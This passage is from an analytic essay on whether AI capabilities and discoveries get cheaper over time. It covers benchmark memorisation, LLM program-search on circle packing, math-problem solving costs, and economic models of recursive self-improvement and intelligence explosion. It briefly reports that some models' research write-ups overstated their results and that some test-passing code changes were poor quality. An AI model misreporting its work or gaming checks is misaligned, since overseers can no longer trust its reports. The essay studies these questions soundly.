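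If many improvements depend on scale, old capabilities won't all get cheaper at the same yearly rate. A capability that once required a small model would get cheaper slowly, because the best new methods barely help at that size, while one that recently required a very large model would get cheaper much faster. This and the greater reach of newer models could each explain part of the difference between high and low scores in the price data.

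Some estimates are much lower than Ho and colleagues' sixfold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that, after the initial step of adopting well-tuned transformers, the design most language models use, improvements to the core learning method have probably produced less than a tenfold efficiency gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. The essay counts improvements such as better training data and longer context separately, which explains some of the difference. Experiments can also miss gains. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, notes that one study by Gundlach and colleagues tested the removal of only six components and lists many newer techniques in DeepSeek and Kimi models that the study left out.

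### When the newer model has seen the test

These comparisons are valid only if models with the same score are equally capable. Benchmark questions and their solutions often end up online, where developers collect training data, so later models are more likely to have been trained on them. Developers may also train models on similar questions because the benchmark has become important. Either can give a newer, cheaper model the same score as a more capable older one.

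Suppose an old model solves 60 of 100 questions without having seen any of them. A cheaper new model has memorised the answers to 30 and solves 43% of the other 70, so it also scores 60. On new questions it would score only 43%. Gundlach and colleagues measure progress by the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale, going from 43% to 60% is a gain of 0.69, so memorising 30 answers would look like about a year of progress for the best-value models on GPQA, which gained 0.68 a year at constant cost.

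Memorisation distorts the trend only if it becomes more common in later models. Combining many benchmarks, as Ho and colleagues did, reduces the effect of any one leaked test but doesn't help if most tests leak over time. Studying individual tasks doesn't solve the problem either. A memorised task would count as a gain in reach and reliability, and probably in efficiency, because a model needs few tokens to write down a memorised answer.

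A better check is to test models on tasks they can't have seen. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), a small model practised controlling a robot on nine tabletop tasks. On RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark absent from its training, its success rate rose from 14.0% to 52.4%, so memorised tasks can't explain the gain. The price studies would be more convincing if they compared old and new models on questions written after both had finished training. Until someone does this, the estimates of three- and sixfold yearly savings may be too high by an unknown amount.

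Even without memorisation, newer models can match an old score with worse work. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* cites a METR study in which software maintainers reviewed code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected some of these changes because they were poorly written, broke something else or missed the point of the request. The share they would have rejected grew from one generation of models to the next, so some of the apparent saving at a fixed score came from accepting worse code.

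## Repeated attempts at the same open optimisation problems

An open optimisation problem has only a best answer so far, and anyone can check whether a new one is better, whereas a benchmark question usually has one right answer, which a model can memorise. Since 2025 several research groups have tried language models on the same few open problems. One popular problem is to place 26 circles inside a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The circles can differ in size but can't overlap.

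A simple arrangement comes within 4% of the record. Five rows of five circles, each with a radius of 0.1, give a total radius of 2.5, and a 26th circle with a radius of about 0.041 fits in a gap between four of them. By 2012 the best known total was 2.634, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025), a paper on one of the newer systems. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, raised it by about 0.07% to 2.63586. Later systems raised it another 0.005% to 2.63598. Nobody has proved that this is the maximum.

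Much smaller differences may not be improvements, because some checkers accept tiny overlaps. One open-source checker allows errors of up to one millionth, which can raise the total by about 0.000016 without a better arrangement.

### How a language model searches for a packing

These systems usually ask the language model for a program that produces a packing, not for the packing itself. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a typical version. The scaffold keeps an archive of programs and their scores. In each round it picks a parent program, favouring high scorers that it hasn't used often. It shows the model the parent's code and score, along with a few other programs as examples. The model then edits part of the parent, rewrites it or combines it with another program. If the result looks almost identical to a program in the archive, another model decides whether it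 is different enough to be worth running. A checker runs the new program, confirms that the circles stay inside the square without overlapping, and adds up their radii. The program then joins the archive as a possible parent.

Each program can run a long search of its own. ShinkaEvolve's best program places the circles in a spiral, adjusts them with a standard numerical optimiser, and makes random moves to escape local optima. A single program may therefore try thousands of packings, so the number of programs is a poor measure of the total computation used.

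Other groups changed the loop. TTT-Discover, introduced in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026), keeps training the language model on its own attempts at the problem, in 50 rounds of 512 programs. *Squeeze Evolve* (Maheswaran, Lakhani and colleagues, 2026) favoured programs that its two open models had generated with high confidence, and used the checker only to score a final sample of 128.

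The table lists the main attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) is the source of the cost for ShinkaEvolve, and *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the count for ThetaEvolve. The count for Squeeze Evolve is based on the assumption that each of its 50 rounds produced 128 programs. The cost for TTT-Discover is an estimate for a run with a larger model.

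| System | Best sum | Programs written | Models | Cost of model use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve, first version (2025) | 2.63586 | – | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | – |
| ShinkaEvolve (2025) | 2.63598 | 150 | Five models from Anthropic and OpenAI | About $12 |
| AlphaEvolve, second version (2025) | 2.63598 | – | Gemini 2.0 Pro and Flash | – |
| ThetaEvolve (2025) | 2.63598 | 204,800 | One open model, 8 billion parameters | – |
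| TTT-Discover (2026) | 2.63598 | 25,600 | Qwen3-8B, 8 billion parameters | About $500 |
| Squeeze Evolve (2026) | 2.63590 | About 6,400 | GPT-OSS-120B and 20B | – |
| Discovery Loop (September 2026) | 2.63598 | 13 | Claude Fable 5.1 | $28 for 12 problems |

The reported cost rose from about $12 to $500, then fell to about $2.30 per problem, so there is no steady decline to attribute to better models. AlphaEvolve's second version beat the first using the same models. Two systems matched the record with 8-billion-parameter models, which were far less capable than the leading models of the time.

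The dollar figures also leave out the cost of running the programs. TTT-Discover gives each program on its mathematical problems up to ten minutes, so 25,600 programs could take up to 178 days of computing. The figures often leave out failed runs too. Xing and colleagues note that FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, succeeded in 4 of 140 runs, while some later papers report only their best run. At $12 a run, that success rate would make the expected cost of a success $420.

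General-purpose solvers can also find good packings without a language model. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, gave the rules of the problem to two such solvers. For 32 circles they reached 2.93957, compared with 2.93794 for AlphaEvolve's first version. They tried up to five solver settings, which would take about 21 hours on one processor core at their usual time limits. The old records may have lasted mainly because few people had used modern solvers on them.

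### Ten records for $28

*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes Discovery Loop, the last system in the table. Discovery Loop gives Claude Fable 5.1 the best solver so far, a scoreboard and the last 12 ideas tried, and prompts it to write a complete replacement for the solver. Sander ran the system overnight on a home computer for packings of 26 and 32 circles and ten larger sizes between 101 and 114 circles. It beat the published records for all ten larger sizes by 2.4% to 5.4%, and Packomania, the website that keeps these records, accepted the results. Model usage cost $27.72.

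However, the solver Sander started with had beaten all ten records before the first call to the language model, and accounts for more than three-quarters of the total gain.

The old records were also weak. The best packing of 102 circles must be at least as good as the best packing of 101, because one can always add a tiny circle. Yet the old record was 5.164 for 101 circles and 5.055 for 102, and the records for 103, 105 and 106 were also below 5.164. Anyone could have broken these four of the ten records without any search, by adding tiny circles to the published packing of 101.

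On the much-studied packings of 26 and 32 circles, the system came within a millionth of the records but didn't beat them. Progress slowed sharply during the night. The first $4.96 of model use added 0.57 to the combined score of the 12 packings, and the remaining $22.76 added about 0.02. Sander calculates that the cost of a given gain rose 130-fold while the model stayed the same.

### Prompts, known answers and scaffolds

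ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt gives the best known total as 2.635, recommends circles of different sizes, suggests where to put them and names a suitable numerical optimiser. Gideoni and colleagues ran the system three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. It reached its published record in all three runs with the usual prompt and in one of the three with the minimal prompt. If each run costs $12, these success rates imply an expected cost per success of $12 with the usual prompt and $36 with the minimal one. Six runs are too few to be sure that the prompt made a difference. If it had no effect and the four successes were distributed at random among the six runs, all three runs with the usual prompt would succeed one time in five.

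The most useful hint is probably to use an optimiser. The best programs from several systems start with a simple pattern of circles and use a standard optimiser to adjust it. Xing and colleagues found that a run's success depended on when the model first called one, which happened in round 13 of one run but only after round 437 of another. Naming the optimiser in the prompt removes this wait and, in Solomonoff's terms, raises the probability of the solution without changing the model.

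Some systems have even more information about the answer. *CodeEvolve* (2025) gives its model AlphaEvolve's total to 16 decimal places as the target to beat. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for coordinates or code that produce a total near 2.6359. Newer models may also have been trained on the winning packings. Gideoni and colleagues avoided this problem by using Gemini 2.5, whose training data end in January 2025, before AlphaEvolve's result. Sander used a much newer model, whose training data could include the packings.

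Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much a complicated scaffold helps. Their simplest method generates many independent programs and keeps the best. A second method works in batches and gives the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without errors, whatever their scores. With a budget of $20 per problem, the second method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine mathematical problems. On the 26-circle problem it reached 2.63590, against ShinkaEvolve's 2.63598.

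The scaffold matters more on some other problems. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took a task from a past contest, writing a fast program for graphics chips, and compared two ways of using the same model for 25,600 attempts. The fastest program from independent attempts ran in 5,390 microseconds on one type of chip. With training between rounds of attempts, the fastest ran in 1,161 microseconds, which beat the top human entry of 1,371.

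People can also make a search easier by restating the problem. On one of the nine problems, AlphaEvolve had improved a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, where lower is better. Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the problem in a form that covers more possible solutions, and all three of their methods then reached 0.3482 for the same $20, an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Cheap search still falls far short on some problems, such as finding how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement with 593, probably with a much larger budget and more expert help, while none of the $20 methods got above 438.

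### A test that would isolate the model

Xing and colleagues came closest to measuring the effect of the model alone. They gave five small open models the same prompt, checker and starting program, and repeated each setting ten times. Larger models did better with the same number of calls, but each call used more computing. Most of their advantage disappeared at equal amounts of computing. On the circles, the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then followed almost the same curve until they neared the record. The smallest models still did worse at equal computing, so a model apparently needs some minimum ability before extra calls can make up for its size.

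A better way of dividing the calls between parallel runs raised average scores by 12.3% over the strongest standard scaffold, without changing the model. But the experiment compared small models of different sizes, so it can't measure how much newer frontier models have reduced the cost.

A test of that would need problems whose answers no model could have seen. For example, researchers could ask models to pack 26 circles into a square with one corner missing, and run ordinary solvers for a long time to get a reference score. They would give old and new models the same scaffold, starting program, processor time and hint-free prompt, with no internet access. They would choose several target scores in advance and record the cost of every run, including failed ones. A second set of runs with expert hints would measure how much of the benefit a better prompt can provide.

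By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 40% to 80% takes about 23 runs of each model. At $12 a run, comparing two models this way would cost about $550, little more than one run of TTT-Discover.

### Are new records coming faster?

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looks for a change in the pace of public discoveries around January 2026. It covers seven long-running series of improvements to algorithms and software.

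| Series | Record up to August 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| NanoGPT speedrun | Training about 700 times faster since 2019; five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun (training an image classifier) | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize (compressing a Wikipedia text) | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi (a commercial mixed-integer solver) | Yearly speed gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% from 2022 to 2025 |
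| MIPLIB (a collection of mixed-integer problems) | Most new solutions in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish (chess) | About 50 Elo points a year since 2013; one small speed-up credited to AI |
| Matrix-multiplication exponent | Down by 0.0024 between 2010 and 2024 |

METR found no clear acceleration in progress on any of these problems. The NanoGPT speedrun had progressed faster since September 2025, possibly because contributors used AI without mentioning it, but METR could not tell whether the pace had really changed. By contrast, reports of security flaws had risen sharply. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026.

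METR offers four possible explanations for the difference. People may have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws. Language models may be better suited to some kinds of discovery than others. AI companies may keep algorithmic improvements secret, and some restrict how much their public models can help develop leading AI systems. Finally, the data may be worse in some fields, which would hide an acceleration.

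METR found the result surprising because TTT-Discover had improved on the best known answers to several problems for a few hundred dollars each. The amount of earlier work on each problem may partly explain the difference. On a problem Erdős posed in 1955, TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by about 0.013%. In the graphics-chip contest, its program was more than twice as fast as the best human entry on one type of chip. METR chose its seven series because they have long, dense histories, so people had probably made most of the easy improvements. Sander's results show the same contrast, with large gains on neglected packings and none on the famous ones.

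The pace of improvement can also stay the same when the effort required changes. If Stockfish's developers used AI to do the same work in half the time and spent the time saved on something else, the program would still gain 50 points a year.

One of the seven series, the matrix-multiplication exponent, changed completely soon after the survey. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 2.25, a drop about 50 times as large as all the progress between 2010 and 2024. In November it published a proof that the exponent can go no lower. The computer-checked version covers only methods that never divide, according to *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). As Kasanmascheff explains in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, the proof starts from networks that check a list for repeated entries. A lower exponent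 would make it possible to compress many such networks into one, further than a known limit allows.

### What a count of solved problems leaves out

Mathematics accelerated even more visibly. In its August survey, METR could name only three problems from five well-known older lists that AI had helped to solve in 2026, and it called this weak evidence. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers containing at least 372 full or partial proofs, each of which took about three hours of computing, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). In December the LessWrong essay *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in six months, which was more than between 1992 and 2025 combined and far above the previous record of four in a whole year.

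This wave is strong evidence that the newer systems can find solutions that earlier ones couldn't on the budgets people gave them. The wave didn't come mainly from searching for counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

But a count of solutions doesn't measure what each one cost. If a company spends ten times as much and solves ten times as many problems, the average cost per solution hasn't changed. To calculate that average, we need the total spent on all attempts, including those that failed.

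In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten problems for less than $2,000 each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company didn't disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the problems it tried. If that is right and a failed attempt also cost $2,000, each solution cost between $40,000 and $200,000 when failures are included.

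According to a research summary quoted on Backlist, an AI agent tried 353 open Erdős problems and solved 9, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If that means $300 for every problem it tried, the total was about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution.

Counts of solved problems also depend on when the list's maintainers record each solution. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the main online list of Erdős problems changed from open to solved between the start of 2024 and August 2025. Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, so a raw count of status changes would date those solutions to the wrong year.

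A solution can become much cheaper to find once people know that it exists. One of OpenAI's ten results was a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a long-standing question in algebra. After the announcement, models that were already public also proved it in ordinary chat sessions, as Zvi describes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The later users didn't have to find out which open problems a model could solve, so their low cost leaves out part of the original search, even if nobody gave the models a hint about the proof.

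### Success rates on the unit-distance problem

Repeated attempts at one problem give a more direct measure of cost. In May 2026, one of OpenAI's models solved Erdős's unit distance problem. OpenAI then ran its models on the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and published a curve of the success rate. The success rate accounts for failed attempts, so dividing the cost of an attempt by it gives the cost-of-pass at each level of spending.

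Curves for successive models on the same problem would come close to answering whether old problems get cheaper to solve. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică veche* reports that a second model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reproduced the result in eight attempts in a PNAS study. If the first success came on the eighth attempt, the true success rate could be from about 0.3% to 41%, which is far too little data to compare costs.

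The unit-distance problem is also atypical. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős problems, then measured the curve for one that it already knew the model could solve. The model's success rate on an average problem in the collection is probably lower. More test-time compute might or might not raise the rate on the problems it never solved, and we can't tell which from the curve for the unit-distance problem.

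## Whether cheaper search would speed up AI research

A better AI system can help its developers build its successor, unlike a better packing of circles, which doesn't help anyone find the next one. If each new system also makes it cheaper to find improvements, AI research could speed up with each one. Researchers have recently tested how well models do parts of this work, but each test measures a different cost.

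### Tests on research tasks

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company gives every new model the same code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of checks. In May 2025, Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

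The human figure is the time needed to reach a fixed score, a fourfold speed-up. The models' figures are the scores they reached on a budget that Anthropic didn't publish. Mythos Preview might have reached a fourfold speed-up within minutes or only after many hours, so we can't calculate how much cheaper it is than a person. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would get 52 times faster. The comparison between models is more reliable because they all started from the same code.

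Anthropic did publish a cost for another experiment, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. A group of agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the researchers worked 40 hours each at METR's price of $150 an hour, their time cost $12,000. The agents cost somewhat more and closed about four times as much of the gap, but without their score curve we don't know how much they had spent when they passed 23%. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

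*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how much computing a model's experiments use before it matches an expert. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new research tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. The model being tested describes an experiment, and a coding agent (always Opus 4.8) writes the code, runs it on a single H100, a chip for training AI systems, and reports the result. A run ends after 40 hours of computing or 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts to work under the same limits with the same coding agent, and used the best expert attempt at each task as the human baseline.

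The reported "compute multiplier" compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model finishes below the expert, the comparison uses the computing time the expert needed to pass the model's final score. Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier of the leading models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

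This is a fixed-score cost, but it includes only the experiments, not the tokens, which a model can use without limit within the 120 hours. Including the tokens wouldn't reverse the result, since an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 and an average expert attempt cost $9,123.

Final scores show no such acceleration. Relative to the expert's score, they doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. The shape of the score curves may explain part of the difference. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 10 hours of computing and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.25, and a model that finishes at 1.0 has a multiplier of 1. The second model's result is only 11% better, but it counts as a fourfold reduction in computing. The computing needed to match an expert can therefore fall very quickly while the best result a model can reach improves slowly.

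All eight tasks have fast and reliable scoring, which much of AI research lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by 51% and 60%. With so few tasks, these drops could be due to chance. The experts whose attempts set the baseline also had the scoring rule, which put the models at a disadvantage in the comparison.

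TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile problem. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time.

Epoch AI tested a harder kind of search in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, although they had already been exposed to the human method.

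This result gives only a lower limit on the cost of reaching a fixed score. The first two models would have to spend more than they did to match the human method, but nobody knows whether they would need twice as much or would fail on any budget.

The TasteVal runs contained no inventions either. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model classify 540 of the submissions by originality, and it found none with a major component that was new to the literature. It found none among the experts' submissions either, of which 72% combined published techniques and 20% only tuned them. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a method, so TasteVal can't show whether people are better than models at inventing them.

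*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, points out that tests of this kind are limited to narrow tasks with easily verified results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions instead. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

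Suppose a company can afford 100 times as much AI labour but has no more chips than before. If every idea needs an experiment, most of the new ideas will have to wait for chips. Anthropic has already hit a similar bottleneck in programming, where its models now write code faster than people can review it.

Economists call two inputs complements if having more of one is of little use without more of the other, and substitutes if one can largely replace the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula that covers both cases. It combines research computing, K, and labour, L, into total research effort, F:

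F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight given to computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ). The table shows research effort when γ is one half and computing stays at 1.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
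| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 100 | 2,550 |

Extra labour can at most double research effort if σ is 0.5, but effort keeps rising almost in proportion to labour if σ is 2.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how much labour and computing OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages in this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The resulting σ of 2.58 means that each 1% fall in the price of computing relative to wages went with a rise of about 2.6% in computing per employee, so on this estimate labour and computing are good substitutes.

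They then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw computing power. A company with 100 times as much computing power can't run more of these experiments if its largest models also need 100 times as much. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

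The estimates conflict because a unit of computing got cheaper relative to wages, while a full-size experiment got more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. Judged by the unit price, this means they were replacing labour with computing, but judged by the price of an experiment, it means labour was a poor replacement, because companies kept buying experiments as the price rose.

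The data are too weak to decide between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and didn't know how much computing any company used for research. They assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of full-size experiments a company can run constant in their data, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with about 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

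The effect of cheaper search also depends on which part of it gets cheaper. Suppose σ is 0.5 and a company already has 100 units of labour for each unit of computing. Increasing labour another hundredfold would raise its research effort by 1%. Getting 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, as Opus 5.5 did compared with the experts, would more than double that effort. Cheaper tokens would therefore help such a company little, but a model that needed fewer experiments would help it a lot.

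More efficient training code also makes experiments cheaper, but Whitfill and Wu point out that it doesn't change the number of full-size experiments a company can run. If companies use the saving to train larger models, the experiments have to grow as well.

TasteVal provides some direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had used 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. Its experiments became 1.38 times as efficient, though the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes no gain. The total cost of a run rose by 53%.

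In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing the results. A simple baseline is to guess that each experiment will score the same as the one before it. Models have closed half the gap between that baseline's error and the error that random variation makes unavoidable. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. A model that can predict a result doesn't need to run the experiment, but surprising results, which it is least likely to predict, may be the most valuable.

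### When AI labour outruns rising difficulty

Even if there is no bottleneck, research speeds up only if the supply of labour grows fast enough to make up for improvements becoming harder to find, as Bloom and colleagues found in several other technologies. The economist Charles Jones combined these effects in a growth equation in 1995, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* takes as a starting point:

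Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI, we can treat it as software efficiency, so when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much work. Ȧ is how fast A rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β, which is positive, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

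The growth rate of A is Ȧ/A, or δL^λ/A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. But if AI systems do the research, better software also increases the supply of labour. With C chips, L equals C × A, and the equation becomes:

Ȧ = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Each doubling of A now multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because improvements are harder to find. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

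| λ | β | Growth rate after each doubling | Months taken by the first four doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 15% higher | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | unchanged | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 19% lower | 12, 14.8, 18.2, 22.4 |

Ord notes that this describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence, because better software only lets a company run more AI researchers of the same ability. If the researchers also became more able, progress could be faster than the equation predicts.

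In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the same comparison with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two such researchers.

| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers at work | 1 | 2 | 4 |
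| *Difficulty triples each time* | | | |
| Papers needed | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| *Difficulty rises by half each time* | | | |
| Papers needed | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months needed | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

If difficulty triples, progress slows down. If it rises by only half, progress speeds up so much that efficiency in the model becomes infinite after eight months. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second case it takes less computing, because the number of chips is fixed and they run for less time.

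When the amount of computing grows, AI research can speed up even if search does not become more efficient. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, counts a process as recursive self-improvement only if successors make comparable improvements more efficiently. He points out that progress can accelerate without this if people add resources faster than the work per improvement rises. The work can also move from people to machines. Each improvement might then take more computing but fewer human hours, which would speed up progress as long as human hours were the limit.

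Forethought represents the balance between the two effects with a single number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. It corresponds to λ/β in Jones's equation. Growth accelerates if r is above 1. Epoch AI's central estimates of r are 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for SAT solvers. The value for image recognition could be anywhere between 0.8 and 2.4.

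These figures cover only gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson also allowed for new abilities and for improvements made after the initial training, and got a range of roughly 1 to 4. But researchers made all this progress while their supply of computing was growing, and some of the progress may have depended on larger experiments. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a company with a fixed number of chips.

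This range leaves the question open. Suppose the first doubling takes 30 days. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the company completes three in the first year. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the equation reaches infinity after 102 days.

### A test of the feedback loop today

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a condition that AI companies could check with their own data. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing or other outside inputs. Whether this happens depends on the product of three quantities:

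- **Return to research.** This is how much the efficiency of algorithms grows when research effort grows by 1%. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1.
- **Effect of efficiency on capability.** A doubling in efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which builds on Ho and colleagues' scale.
- **Effect of capability on research.** This is how much more research a company gets done when its models gain one point. It is the least certain of the three.

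With these values for the first two, acceleration sustains itself if each point adds at least 15% to research effort. Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so a company that switched to Opus 4.8 would have to become about 15% more productive at research to meet that threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Sonnet 3.7, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, but the condition would require roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat below fourfold. The calculation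 also combines the productivity gain reported for Mythos Preview with the capability score of Opus 4.8.

The conclusion could change with the estimate of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues later estimated that algorithms improve sixfold a year. If that is right and research effort still triples each year, the return to research is 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. Research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, since OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the threshold rises to about 23%. In a later note on the paper, METR researchers who worked on it call these estimates a very loose first draft and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

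The calculation also leaves out the possibility that better models need fewer experiments. In TasteVal, the compute multiplier doubled for every 4.6 points on the capability index, equivalent to about 15% more experimental computing per point. When Jaffe and Sherburn added this effect to the model, the acceleration in a fully automated company sustained itself across most of the plausible range for the value of more capable AI researchers. If a third of spending still went to people, the acceleration sustained itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations because the model assumes that a trend from small tasks on one chip also holds for the largest AI systems.

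Any acceleration might also be short. Suppose two stages of building a model each take half of the computing, and AI systems are good at improving only one of them. If they make that stage 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only 1.98 times as efficient, and further work on that stage gains almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues expect such short spurts because AI is likely to help most where results are easy to check. The apple-picking model also predicts a temporary jump.

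### Why the length of each round matters

Jones's equation models progress as continuous, as if every small gain helped with research immediately. In practice, a company has to find improvements, build a new system and deploy it before that system can contribute. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

He proved that a series of rounds leads to infinite capability within a finite time only if the rounds' generation times add up to a finite total and their gains add up to infinity. The gains don't have to grow from round to round. Adding one point each time is enough if the rounds get shorter quickly enough.

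Ord takes an example from a 1985 model by Solomonoff, in which AI systems doing research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the next takes half a year, and so on. Any finite number of doublings takes less than four years in total, so speed passes every finite level before the fourth year ends.

For comparison, the rounds in the right half of the table always take a year but bring much larger gains. Each system adds the square of its own capability.

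| Round | Shrinking rounds: years elapsed | Speed of computers | One-year rounds: years elapsed | Capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
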